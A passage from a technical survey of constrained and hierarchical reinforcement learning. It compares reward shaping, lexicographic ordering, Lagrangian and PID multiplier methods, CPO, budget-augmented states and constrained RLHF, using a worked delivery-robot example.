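[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

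However many steps a run has, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever a run can end, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The policy doesn't control that state, so shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return and doesn't change which policy is best.

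For the delivery robot, the potential could be −0.5 times the number of steps to the destination, which is −5 at the start. Without discounting, shaping then adds 5 to the return of every run, including one in which the robot waits. The average returns of SHORT, DETOUR and WAIT before any penalty become 14, 12 and 5, and the differences between them stay the same.

The condition about the end of the run is easy to miss. A program that applies shaping only to steps the robot travels would add nothing to WAIT. DETOUR would then have an unearned advantage of 5 over WAIT, which would raise the upper limit on the useful penalty in the second version from 700 to 1,200.

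#### Shaping for sub-policies

A controller chooses again only when a sub-policy ends. Adding up the shaping over the k steps of a sub-policy gives, by the same cancellation,

γᵏΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s and s′ are the states in which it starts and ends. Discounting just once per sub-policy breaks the cancellation. For example, let a 30-step sub-policy raise the potential from 4 to 6 at γ = 0.99. The correct shaping reward is about 0.44, but discounting once gives 1.94. The error is larger for longer sub-policies, so the controller would learn to favour them.

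#### What the guarantee leaves out

Potential-based shaping can't repair a penalty that is too small. At P = 20, SHORT remains the delivery robot's best-scoring choice under any potential.

The guarantee also doesn't cover how quickly a learner finds the best policy, or whether it finds it at all. For learners that keep a table of values, shaping has the same effect as starting the value estimates at Φ instead of zero. This speeds up learning if Φ is a good guess, but otherwise the learner has to correct the estimates. If the straight line to the destination runs through a busy aisle, a potential based on distance will draw the robot there early in training. The robot may commit many violations before it learns to go around, and it may never learn to if it stops exploring too soon.

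Training code can also break the guarantee. If it clips rewards to between −1 and 1, a single shaping loss of 3 counts as a loss of only 1. A robot that then recovers the lost potential in six steps of 0.5 still receives the full 3, so it can again gain reward by going in circles, a net 2 per loop.

### Safety before target before comfort

*Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021) builds the potential from the requirements. Its method, HPRS, divides them into three classes. Safety requirements must hold at every step, the single target requirement is the goal of the task, and comfort requirements, such as smooth steering, should hold as often as possible. "Hierarchical" refers to the ranking of requirements, not to a controller with sub-policies.

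Each requirement gets a score between 0 and 1 in every state. A safety score is 1 if the requirement holds and 0 if it doesn't, while target and comfort scores can take any value in between. With one safety score S, a target score T and comfort scores C₁ to Cₙ, the potential is

Ψ = S + S·T + S·T·(C₁ + … + Cₙ)

Because of the multiplication, progress towards the target counts only while the agent is safe, and comfort counts for little until the agent is near the target. The full reward for a step is R + Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s), where R is 1 if the step reaches the target and 0 otherwise.

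Suppose a delivery robot is safe and halfway to its destination, with one comfort score of 0.8. Its potential is 1 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9. If it enters an occupied aisle, the potential drops to 0 and it loses 1.9. If the run then continued, the robot would regain the 1.9 on leaving the aisle. The loss and gain would cancel, so this reward would give it no lasting reason to stay out. HPRS therefore ends the run at a safety violation, so the robot loses its chance to reach its destination.

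#### Results on eight tasks

The later paper, *HPRS*, compares the method with several others on eight simulated tasks, using 500 test episodes per task for each method. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent stayed safe and reached the target. For agents trained with HPRS, it also gives the share in which they stayed safe. "Expert reward" is the handwritten reward for each task, "equal weights" is a plain sum of the requirements, and "logic score" is a robustness score for the whole run.

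| Task | HPRS: safe | HPRS: safe and on target | Expert reward | Equal weights | Logic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole with obstacle | 92% | 87% | 78% | 90% | 0% |
| Lunar lander with obstacle | 91% | 91% | 72% | 91% | 0% |
| Two-legged walker | 96% | 96% | 99% | 40% | 45% |
| Two-legged walker, rough ground | 85% | 85% | 29% | 3% | 0% |
| Driving a track | 97% | 73% | 74% | 69% | 32% |
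| Following a car | 100% | 99% | 97% | 73% | 12% |
| Four-legged robot | 90% | 90% | 96% | 73% | 0% |
| Humanoid | 99% | 74% | 99% | 0% | 0% |

HPRS is the most consistent of the automatic methods. Weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 for the three classes did about as well as HPRS on the driving track, at 75%, but reached only 7% on the four-legged robot. Agents trained on the logic score were often safe without reaching the target. On rough ground, for example, they stayed safe in 98% of episodes but never arrived, like a delivery robot that always chooses WAIT. Agents trained on Balakrishnan and Deshmukh's windowed scores reached the target safely in 49% of lunar lander episodes and in none on the other seven tasks. The HPRS researchers wrote their own versions of the competing methods, so some of these gaps could come from the implementation.

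HPRS puts safety first in the reward, which affects what the agent learns to prefer but doesn't limit violations, so its safety requirements are still not hard constraints. The cart-pole agents broke a safety requirement in 8% of episodes, and the walkers on rough ground did so in 15%.

#### The effect of comfort requirements

The researchers also trained agents without the comfort requirements. With the requirements, the two-legged walker kept its body at a comfortable angle 80% of the time instead of 33%. On the driving track, the car's control was smooth 70% of the time instead of 32%, and it stayed below the maximum speed 99% of the time instead of 36%, but it stayed above the minimum speed only 48% of the time instead of 89%. The experiment removed only the comfort requirements, so it doesn't show how much the agents gained from ranking safety first.

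The discount factor probably explains part of these gains. Comfort appears only in the shaping, which isn't supposed to change the best policy, but the proof of that assumes no discounting. The agents trained with γ = 0.99 and the shaping reward Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s), which leaves out γ, so the potentials don't cancel completely. In effect, the agent earns about 1% of the potential at every step, plus the potential of its final state, which makes comfort a small separate reward. A designer who needs the guarantee should use the discounted form, γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s), set the final potential to zero, and put any preference that should affect the best policy in the base reward.

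The researchers also ran the driving policies on F1TENTH cars, which are one-tenth the size of real cars. They trained the policies in simulation, varying the sensor noise and the steering and speed responses. The physical car completed a full lap of a narrow track and, in a separate test, followed another car at a comfortable distance. These demonstrations show that the policies can work on hardware, but the paper gives no collision rate for them.

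### Strict priorities without weights

Lexicographic methods compare policies on the most important objective first and use the next one only to break a tie. With violations first and return second, DETOUR wins in the first version of the delivery example because it ties with WAIT on violations and delivers parcels. In the second version, WAIT wins because a violation rate of zero beats 1%, however much a delivery is worth. Strict priority therefore has the same effect as a penalty above 700.

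*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to learn policies that put one objective ahead of another. One learns a separate value estimate for each objective. In each state, it keeps the actions whose value for the first objective is within a small tolerance of the best, then chooses among them using the second. The other is an actor-critic method that improves the second objective while a weight adjusted during training (a multiplier) keeps the first from getting worse. Neither method uses a fixed penalty or requires the designer to know in advance how safe the agent can be.

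A larger tolerance could fix the second version. With a tolerance of 0.02 violations, the agent treats DETOUR as equal to WAIT and chooses it for its higher return. But the value-based method is proven to find the right policy only if the tolerance is smaller than the smallest difference between any two actions, which is at most 0.01 here. For larger tolerances, Skalse and colleagues prove only that the loss on the first objective is at most the tolerance divided by 1 − γ, since the agent may give up a little at every decision. At γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.02 allows a loss of up to 2 violations per run, so the bound doesn't protect against violations by a robot that commits at most one.

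In their experiments on a large grid with unsafe squares and occasional random moves, the actor-critic versions earned more reward than three constrained methods and were about as safe as the two safer ones. The value-based version was the safest of all but earned no reward. In a simulated road intersection, every method had about as many collisions as an agent acting at random, but still learned to reach its destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, because the agent improves the second objective when the first is too difficult. This is dangerous when the first objective is a hard constraint, because the rising return could hide the lack of progress on safety. The methods also do not limit violations during training.

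#### Thresholds

A threshold makes the ranking less extreme. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, study rankings in which an objective stops mattering once it is good enough. If the specification allows violations on 2% of runs, DETOUR and WAIT both pass in the second version, and DETOUR ranks first because its return is higher. If no choice passes, the ranking still selects the safest one.

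Thresholds make learning difficult. Q-learning and similar methods work backwards from the end of a task and assume that the best plan from a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. With thresholds, the best plan can depend on that history, because a robot that has already used up its allowance needs a safer plan than one in the same place that hasn't.

Tercan and Prabhu demonstrate another failure with a maze in which reaching the goal takes priority over avoiding bad squares. With discounting, only the last move before the goal has a value that meets the threshold, so everywhere else the agent pursues the goal and ignores the bad squares. Without discounting, every move meets the threshold because the agent could always reach the goal later, so it has no reason to go there at all.

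Their alternative changes the policy directly. At each update, it calculates the change that would improve the most important objective still below its threshold, then adjusts that change so it doesn't harm higher-ranked objectives. In one maze where avoiding bad squares came first, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in at least 90% of test episodes. When reaching the goal came first, only 4 of 10 did. Training failed this often even in a small maze, so the method isn't yet reliable enough for a controller with hard constraints. Tercan and Prabhu expect an actor-critic version to be more stable. Munn and colleagues use a similar idea to resolve conflicts between rewards.

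### Having a language model write the rewards

Another approach has a language model write the reward code from a requirement written in ordinary language. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) do this separately for the two levels of a hierarchical agent. The high-level reward depends on the current state, the sub-policy the controller chooses and the previous one it chose. The low-level reward depends on the state, the current sub-policy and the action.

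A single reward based only on states and actions can't express some of the same rules. For example, "deliver all supplies of one type before switching to another" requires remembering the last delivery. A reward machine could provide this memory too, but someone would have to design its states.

The method uses GPT-4o to write eight candidate rewards at a time from a description of the task, the relevant program code and the desired behaviour. The description includes the rough size of the task reward, so that the new rewards are neither too small to matter nor so large that they disrupt training. The method discards candidates whose code doesn't run, then trains low-level policies and keeps those that complete their subtasks. It trains high-level policies on top of these and keeps those that complete the whole task.

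Qian and colleagues tested 24 candidates for each method in three simulated settings: a rescue mission, a household robot moving food, and a kitchen where an agent makes salad. The table gives the share of task-completing policies that achieved the highest possible score for following the instructions and doing the task.

| Setting | Single reward | Separate rewards for each level |
|---|---|---|
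| Rescue | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| Household | 0% | 62.5% |
| Kitchen | 10% | 92.9% |

In the kitchen, a single reward could in principle express the required chopping order, but the model had to infer from coordinates which vegetable the agent was chopping, and only one candidate did so correctly. Separate rewards let the model refer directly to a sub-policy such as "chop onion". In a study, 30 participants rated how well agents followed the chopping order at 4.47 out of 5 with separate rewards and 1.70 with a single reward.

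The advantage of separate rewards was smaller for the rescue setting's safety rule, which required the agent to avoid hazardous zones while carrying supplies. Among policies that completed the task, 76.9% achieved the best possible safety score with separate rewards and 62.5% with a single reward. Participants rated the two kinds of policy about equally on safety. The agent's state already shows whether it is carrying supplies, so applying the rule doesn't require a memory of earlier choices.

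Even with separate rewards, almost a quarter of the policies that passed the method's filters failed to meet the safety rule. The filters check that the code runs and that the agent completes its task, but not that it avoids the hazards. The method also adds the new rewards to the task reward, so masking can still occur. The new rewards therefore need the same preference test before training as handwritten ones.

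## What changes when the requirement is a constraint instead of a penalty?

When the requirement is a constraint, the designer sets the acceptable number of violations and the training program searches for the right penalty for each violation. The designer no longer has to guess the penalty and learn after training how many violations the controller commits. However, even the right penalty may not determine what the controller should do.

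In a constrained Markov decision process, the problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R(π) is the expected return of policy π, J_C(π) is its expected cost and d is the cost limit. A policy is feasible if it stays within the limit, and return matters only for choosing among feasible policies.

Most algorithms for this problem use the Lagrangian, which combines the return and the cost in one expression:

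L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is never negative. For any fixed λ, the policy faces an ordinary penalty of λ per violation, because the remaining term, λd, is the same for every policy. Training alternates between two updates:

θ ← θ + η_θ ∇(J_R − λJ_C)

λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ(J_C − d))

θ is the policy's parameters, and η_θ and η_λ are step sizes. The first update improves the policy under the current penalty. The second raises the penalty when the cost is over the limit and lowers it when the cost is under.

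### A mixture that no fixed penalty selects

In the second version of the delivery example, suppose the specification sets a cost limit of 0.02 violations per run. If the controller takes SHORT with probability x and DETOUR otherwise, then

expected cost = 0.05x + 0.01(1 − x) = 0.01 + 0.04x

expected return = 9x + 7(1 − x) = 7 + 2x

The cost reaches the limit at x = 0.25. The best policy therefore takes SHORT a quarter of the time and has an average return of 7.5. The constraint's multiplier is 50, the penalty at which SHORT and DETOUR tie.

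Just below that penalty the controller always takes SHORT, and just above it the controller always takes DETOUR. At exactly 50 every mixture of the two scores the same, including SHORT on every run, so nothing in the reward favours 25%. Other cost limits show the same pattern:

| Cost limit | Best policy | Return | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Always SHORT | 9 | 0 to 50 |
| 0.02 | 25% SHORT, 75% DETOUR | 7.5 | 50 |
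| 0.01 | Always DETOUR | 7 | 50 to 700 |
| 0.005 | 50% DETOUR, 50% WAIT | 3.5 | 700 |
| 0 | Always WAIT | 0 | 700 or more |

A fixed penalty can select any of the three policies that always make the same choice, but not the mixtures, unless the learner has an entropy bonus, which makes it randomise anyway. With a temperature of 1, a penalty of about 77 produces the 25% mixture, but the designer would need to know the violation rates to find that number.

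The best policy also commits as many violations as the limit allows. The mixture commits 20 violations per 1,000 deliveries, twice as many as DETOUR, and its total return is 500 higher, or 50 for each extra violation. A limit on the violation rate doesn't prevent any particular violation. A designer who prefers DETOUR's 10 violations to the extra return should set the limit at 0.01.

### Why the multiplier may never settle

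Suppose η_λ is 100, the program measures costs exactly, and the policy becomes optimal for each new multiplier. At λ = 49.5 the controller takes SHORT, and the excess cost of 0.03 raises λ to 52.5. The controller then takes DETOUR for three rounds, each of which lowers λ by 1, and the cycle starts again. The controller takes SHORT in one round out of four, so its average over the cycle matches the best policy. But a designer who stops training during the SHORT round gets a controller that commits 50 violations per 1,000 deliveries.

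Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this problem is general. In their example, a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and the rest in a place between them. Choosing at random between the available moves solves the task. With fixed weights on the regions, the robot either stays in one region forever or spends half its time in the place between them, unless the weights make all policies score equally.

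This happens even though constrained problems of this kind have no duality gap. For any λ, the maximum of the Lagrangian is at least the best feasible return, and with the right λ the two are equal. For the delivery robot, the maximum is 7.8 at λ = 40, 7.5 at λ = 50 and 7.6 at λ = 60. The right λ therefore gives the best feasible return exactly, but it does not determine which of the tied policies achieves it.

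Their remedy is to include the multiplier λ in the policy's state and keep updating it after training, while the robot works. If a policy exists that meets the constraints with room to spare, and some technical conditions hold, the long-run averages then satisfy the constraints with probability 1. In a simulation with four regions to monitor, all 100 test runs met their targets. A delivery robot that updated λ after every run would need 49 runs without a violation to offset one violation. It would also have to detect its own violations, and the guarantee wouldn't limit how many occur on a given day.

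A simpler option for the delivery robot is to save one policy from a SHORT round and one from a DETOUR round, then use the first on a random quarter of runs and the second on the rest. Storing every policy in the cycle soon becomes impractical with large neural networks and many constraints.

### Learning the multiplier with an actor-critic

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) builds the multiplier λ into an actor-critic learner. The reward for each step becomes r − λc, where c is the cost of the step. The critic is updated fastest, the actor more slowly and the multiplier slowest, so the critic has time to adapt to changes in the actor, and both have time to adapt to changes in the multiplier.

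RCPO uses discounted costs in its critic, but it updates the multiplier using the constraint as the designer wrote it, measured over whole runs. A policy therefore can't satisfy the limit by delaying its violations, because the multiplier would keep rising. RCPO converges with probability 1 to a feasible policy if every local minimum of the discounted cost is feasible. This result doesn't guarantee the best return or feasible policies during training.

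Tessler and colleagues tested RCPO on six simulated robots that had to keep their average motor torque below 25% of the maximum. The table compares RCPO with a fixed penalty weight of 0.1.

| Robot | Torque, fixed penalty | Reward, fixed penalty | Torque, RCPO | Reward, RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 32.8% | 16.5 | 24.0% | 72.7 |
| Walker | 13.6% | 823.5 | 25.2% | 591.6 |
| Hopper | 15.7% | 865.9 | 26.0% | 1,138.5 |
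| Humanoid | 28.5% | 1,151.8 | 24.3% | 606.1 |
| Half-cheetah | 13.9% | −0.4 | 26.7% | 1,547.1 |
| Ant | 16.6% | 1,012.2 | 15.2% | 1,031.5 |

The same penalty was too weak for the swimmer but so strong for the half-cheetah that it earned nothing. RCPO came close to the limit or below it on every robot without manual changes to the weight. But it slightly exceeded the limit on three of the six, which violates a hard constraint. It also did badly on the walker, where a policy trained with no penalty used 24.6% torque and earned 3,364.

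### Damping the oscillation

The ordinary multiplier update adds up past excess costs, which makes it slow to react. If the controller overspends for a long time, λ grows large and stays large after the cost has fallen. The controller then becomes too cautious until λ comes down, and the cycle repeats. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a familiar problem in control engineering and applied the standard remedy, a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

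λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Δ is the current excess over the limit, I is the running sum of excesses (never below zero), and ∂ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. Each K coefficient sets the strength of its term. With only the I term, this is essentially the ordinary update.

The proportional term can hold the delivery robot at its mixture. Suppose the integral term has reached 50 and K_P is 100. If the controller takes SHORT on every run, λ is 53, which makes DETOUR the better choice. If it always takes DETOUR, λ is 49, which makes SHORT better. λ is exactly 50 only when the controller takes SHORT on 25% of runs, so a learner that changes its policy in small steps moves towards that mixture instead of jumping past it.

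Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or overshoot with the ordinary multiplier update in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried. In a hard task for a four-legged robot, the proportional term damped the oscillation at all four cost limits tested, and the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot. Raising the integral gain K_I alone also stopped the oscillation, but returns fell because the multiplier kept jumping between extremes.

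The coefficients depend on the scale of the rewards. If the delivery robot's rewards were ten times larger, its multiplier would have to be 500. In the tests, rescaling the cost updates to match the size of the reward updates solved this problem, and the learning curves were almost identical when rewards were ten times larger or smaller.

The PID Lagrangian method has no rigorous analysis of how its proportional and derivative terms affect learning. It also still relies on measured costs, which are noisy when violations are rare. If a controller's true violation rate is 2%, an estimate from 100 runs has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. The proportional and derivative terms respond directly to that noise, so Stooke and colleagues smooth them. The multiplier also can't react until the controller starts committing violations.

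### Staying within the limit at every update

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, set out to keep every policy during training close to the limit, not just the last one. Their method, CPO, solves a small constrained problem at each update. Starting from the current policy π_k, it looks for the policy π that maximises the expected advantage

E[A_R(s, a)]

subject to

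J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d and D(π, π_k) ≤ δ

The reward advantage A_R measures how much more return an action brings than the current policy's average in that state, and A_C does the same for cost. D measures how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones. D must stay below δ because data from the old policy predicts the new policy's cost well only if the two behave similarly. CPO recalculates its multiplier at every update, so the multiplier can't lag as it does in RCPO.

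If each update solves this problem exactly, the new policy's cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. The excess can be large. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, it is about 14, which is useless for a delivery robot that can commit at most one violation per run. In practice CPO also approximates the update. When a bad step takes the policy too far over the limit, the next step ignores reward and only reduces cost.

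CPO did much better in experiments than this bound suggests. Simulated robots had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought the cost almost straight to the limit and held it there, while a learner with the ordinary multiplier update often overshot or became too cautious. In one task, that learner stayed within the limit until about the 350th update, when the robot learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier. Results with a fixed penalty were very sensitive to its size. For the ant robot, a penalty of 1 allowed huge costs, while 5 kept it from learning to earn any reward.

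*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) splits each update into two steps, first improving the reward and then moving to the nearest policy that satisfies the constraint. Both methods are more complicated than a multiplier, and the added complexity doesn't always improve results. Stooke and colleagues cite a later comparison in Safety Gym in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better.

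### Limits on averages, bad runs and every run

A limit on average cost doesn't distinguish one very bad run from several mildly bad ones with the same total cost. The two robots described earlier each commit 100 violations in 1,000 runs, so their averages are equal. In its worst 1% of runs, the robot with 100 bad runs averages one violation per run, and the robot with 10 bad runs averages ten. Only the first robot meets a limit of 2 on this worst-case average (CVaR). Only the second meets a 2% limit on the probability of any violation, because it has violations in 1% of its runs and the first has them in 10%.

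*TRC* (2023) adapts CPO to limits on CVaR. For the delivery robot, which commits at most one violation per run, such a limit is only a stricter cost limit. For example, allowing an average of 0.2 violations in the worst 5% of runs is the same as setting d to 0.01. CVaR is more useful when the total cost can vary widely between runs.

To limit the total cost of every run, the agent needs to observe its remaining cost budget. *Saute RL* (2022) adds this budget to the state. The budget starts at the limit and falls with each cost. The agent receives its normal reward while the budget is zero or more, and a reward of minus infinity once it is negative. Any policy with a chance of exceeding the budget therefore has an expected return of minus infinity, so the best policy stays within budget with probability 1 if any policy can.

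Suppose a run is now a shift of 50 deliveries, with a budget of one violation per shift. After a violation, the robot must choose WAIT for the rest of the shift, since even DETOUR carries some risk. Until then, choosing DETOUR over SHORT earns 2 less on the current delivery but cuts the chance of losing all later earnings by 4 percentage points. This is worth it when the later deliveries are together worth more than 50. The best plan is to take DETOUR for the first 43 deliveries and SHORT for the last seven, as long as no violation has occurred. To follow this plan, a controller must be able to see both its remaining budget and the number of deliveries left.

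With a budget of zero, the robot would never deliver anything. *Saute RL* acknowledges that its guarantee can be too restrictive. The method can train one policy for many budgets, but it doesn't address violations during training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) reduces those violations by changing the starting budget during training.

A program also has to replace minus infinity with a finite number, so the designer must again choose how large the penalty should be. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) instead adds a bounded reward based on how each step changes the tracked cost, much like potential-based shaping. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) also records the cost so far in the state and uses reward penalties to enforce limits on averages,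 probabilities or CVaR. Knowing the exact cost helps the learner identify which actions caused a violation.

### From video games to a general case against fixed penalties

An early argument for constraints as a design tool came from research on video games. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained a character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy 99% of the time. They first tried penalties, testing every combination of seven weights per requirement. With only the marker requirement, all seven runs met it. With the lava requirement added, two of 49 runs produced a policy that met both and did the task well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 runs produced a policy that met them all and did the task well.

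The researchers then replaced the penalty weights with constraints on how often each behaviour occurs, so a designer could directly write "on lava at most 1% of the time". When they temporarily imposed an impossible constraint, its multiplier (the weight it carries during training) grew until learning collapsed. Scaling all the weights to add up to 1 prevented this.

With five constraints at once, the character satisfied them all but never learned the task. Adding a sixth constraint, to reach the goal in 99% of episodes, solved this. Learning was fastest when the multiplier for that constraint also weighted the ordinary task reward. A designer could likewise require the delivery robot to deliver on at least 90% of runs, but this requirement must be compatible with the cost limit. A cost limit of 0.005 would rule it out, because even taking DETOUR on 90% of runs has a cost of 0.009.

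In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) extend the case to deep learning in general, arguing that fixed penalties are often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. Their simplest example minimises cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is x = π/6, where cos x is about 0.87.

The penalised version minimises cos x + c sin x, which curves downwards for every c, so its minimum is always at one end of the range. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is twice the limit. If c is above 1, it is at 0, which meets the limit but gives the worst possible value of cos x. Even the correct multiplier, about 0.58, leads to π/2. Ramirez and colleagues found the right answer at all eight limits they tried by adjusting the multiplier with proportional and integral terms, while the plain update didn't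 converge.

This failure is worse than the one in the delivery example, where the best policy at least ties for the highest score. The failures differ because x must take a single value, while a controller can randomise. Choosing 0 or π/2 with equal probability would make sin x and cos x both average 0.5, and an average cos x of 0.5 is better than 0.87. But half of those choices would exceed the limit, so randomising helps only if the requirement applies to the average.

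#### The tuning experiments

In one experiment, a neural network had to use at most half of its connections. Finding a penalty that brought it within one percentage point of 50% took seven training runs. Merely meeting the limit was easier, since one of the first two runs used only 25.3% of the connections and its training accuracy was 0.02 points below the final model's.

The other experiment is stronger evidence. A classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried the same 20 values as fixed penalties and as step sizes for a multiplier. None of the penalties came within a percentage point of the target, while 15 of the step sizes did. The multiplier method reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the penalty that came closest to the target. They accept that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well find a penalty that works, and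 the multiplier settled at 1.83. A designer who knew roughly where to look could therefore use a penalty, but the multiplier method worked without that knowledge for a wide range of step sizes. The multiplier added about 5% to training time in this experiment and less than 2% in the other.

#### Accountability

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a penalty makes it easy to relax a requirement without anyone noticing. In the second version of the delivery example, lowering the penalty from 60 to 45 looks like routine tuning, but it switches the controller from DETOUR to SHORT and raises violations from 10 to 50 per 1,000 deliveries. Under a constraint, someone would have to raise the stated limit from 0.01 to 0.05 to allow the same change. This argument holds even when a well-chosen penalty would produce the same controller.

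#### What they concede

Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit preferences and quantities with no clear threshold, fit easily into existing training programs, and often work well enough. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and damping it adds settings to tune. A model that meets its limit on the training data may exceed it on new data, though models trained with penalties have the same weakness. Their criticism doesn't cover classical penalty methods, which penalise only the amount by which a solution breaks a constraint.

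Their experiments use supervised learning, and recent results in reinforcement learning are more mixed. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong found that a fixed penalty worked well for their walking robot, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that a learned penalty prevented more failures than constrained methods with a cost limit of zero.

If the specification allows a small, measurable rate of violations, a constraint lets the designer state that rate directly. A large enough penalty can be enough when the specification allows no violations and there is a risk-free way to do the job, so the multiplier is less useful in that case.

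### Constrained training of language models

Developers of language models use the same approach to balance helpfulness and safety. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) trains one model to score responses for helpfulness and another to score them for harm, then adjusts a multiplier to keep the average harm score within a limit. *Safe RLHF-V* extends this to models that also process images, and *SafeVLA* applies constrained training to models that control robots. Harmless responses can have negative harm scores, so very safe answers can offset a harmful one in the average. Counting harmful responses instead of averaging scores would prevent this. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds constraints to GRPO, the training method in which Dong and colleagues found that larger penalties barely reduced harm. A multiplier applied before GRPO rescales the rewards could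 have the same problem and keep growing with little effect on the model's behaviour.

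## Should the controller or its sub-policies enforce the constraint?

A specification usually limits violations over a whole run, but each sub-policy acts for only part of it. The evidence favours having the controller, or a planner in its place, keep the run within the limit while the sub-policies learn to be as safe as their tasks allow. The published methods make different assumptions about the sub-policies and were tested on different tasks, so their results don't show which is best.

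### Which level caused the violation?

When a delivery run ends with a violation, the controller may have chosen the wrong sub-policy, or the sub-policy may have carried out a reasonable choice badly. Suppose that in the second version of the delivery example, more training could cut SHORT's violation rate from 5% to 2% but couldn't improve DETOUR's 1%. A controller that always takes SHORT commits 50 violations per 1,000 deliveries. Retraining SHORT would prevent 30, and retraining the controller to take DETOUR would prevent 40. Any controller that kept delivering would still commit at least 10.

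The training signal for a violation has to reach the level that can prevent it. Many systems reward a sub-policy only for getting closer to its subgoal, so it learns nothing from violating the constraint on the way. In these systems, penalizing the controller can teach it to avoid sub-policies that violate the constraint, but can't train those sub-policies to commit fewer violations.

One solution is to give both levels the same cost. *Safe and Sustainable Electric Bus Charging Scheduling with Constrained Hierarchical DRL* (2025) does this and proves that both levels then have the same expected future cost. Each level can learn from every violation without anyone deciding which level was responsible.

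A designer can't tell from the shared cost which level to retrain, but can find out by starting every sub-policy from the same states in simulation and comparing their violation rates. If one violates the constraint much less often than the sub-policy the controller chose, the controller needs retraining. If all of them violate it often, either the sub-policies need more training or an earlier choice put the robot in a state where violations are hard to avoid.

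### Splitting a limit between sub-policies

Suppose a run is now a round of several deliveries, and the specification allows an average of 0.05 violations per round. The designer requires each sub-policy to average at most 0.01 violations per delivery, which DETOUR just meets. Expected violations add up, so at that rate a round of five deliveries averages 0.05 and meets the limit, but a round of ten averages 0.10, twice the limit, even though every sub-policy meets its own. If violations on different deliveries are independent, about 9.6% of the ten-delivery rounds contain at least one.

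The designer could divide the limit by the largest possible number of deliveries. If that number is 20, each delivery is allowed 0.0025, which DETOUR exceeds. The robot would then choose WAIT throughout a round of four deliveries, although taking DETOUR four times would total only 0.04, which is within the limit of 0.05.

Equal shares are wasteful even when the number of deliveries is known. In a round of three deliveries with a limit of 0.07, taking DETOUR each time uses 0.03 of the limit, which leaves exactly enough to replace one DETOUR with SHORT. If SHORT would gain 2 on each of the first two deliveries and 6 on the third, the controller should save it for the third. With equal shares, the best it could do is take SHORT with probability one third on each delivery, for an average gain of 3.3 per round instead of 6.

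A controller could instead choose a share of the limit for each sub-policy run. Pankayaraj and Varakantham (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Hard Exploration Problems*, give three reasons why this is difficult:

- Costs are usually continuous, so the controller has infinitely many combinations of subgoal and share to choose from.
- A sub-policy rewarded for its distance from the subgoal may stay within a tight share by never reaching the subgoal.
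- It is hard to divide the limit without being too cautious or too lax.

The sub-policy would also have to maximize its reward under any share it received. In *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2023) argue that existing results in constrained reinforcement learning don't make this possible.

More recent work offers partial answers. In *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026), the high level picks a subgoal and then gives it a whole number of units from the remaining budget, which keeps the number of choices finite. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) trains a single-level policy that takes its remaining budget as an input. The method uses cost critics to estimate the smallest budget each action needs, and trains only on budgets at least that large. A hierarchical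 controller could use a similar check to avoid giving DETOUR a share below 0.01.

Splitting is much easier when the system knows each cost before it acts. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints* (2025) uses an upper level to decide what fraction of a maintenance budget to spend. The lower level then solves a knapsack problem to find the best set of repairs that fits the available money. This guarantees that the plan meets both the annual budget and the one for the whole period. The delivery robot can't plan its violations this way because each run of DETOUR has a cost of either 0 or 1 at random.

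### When the sub-policies keep learning

A controller learns what tends to happen after it chooses each sub-policy. If the sub-policies are still training, those outcomes change, and the controller's older data become misleading.

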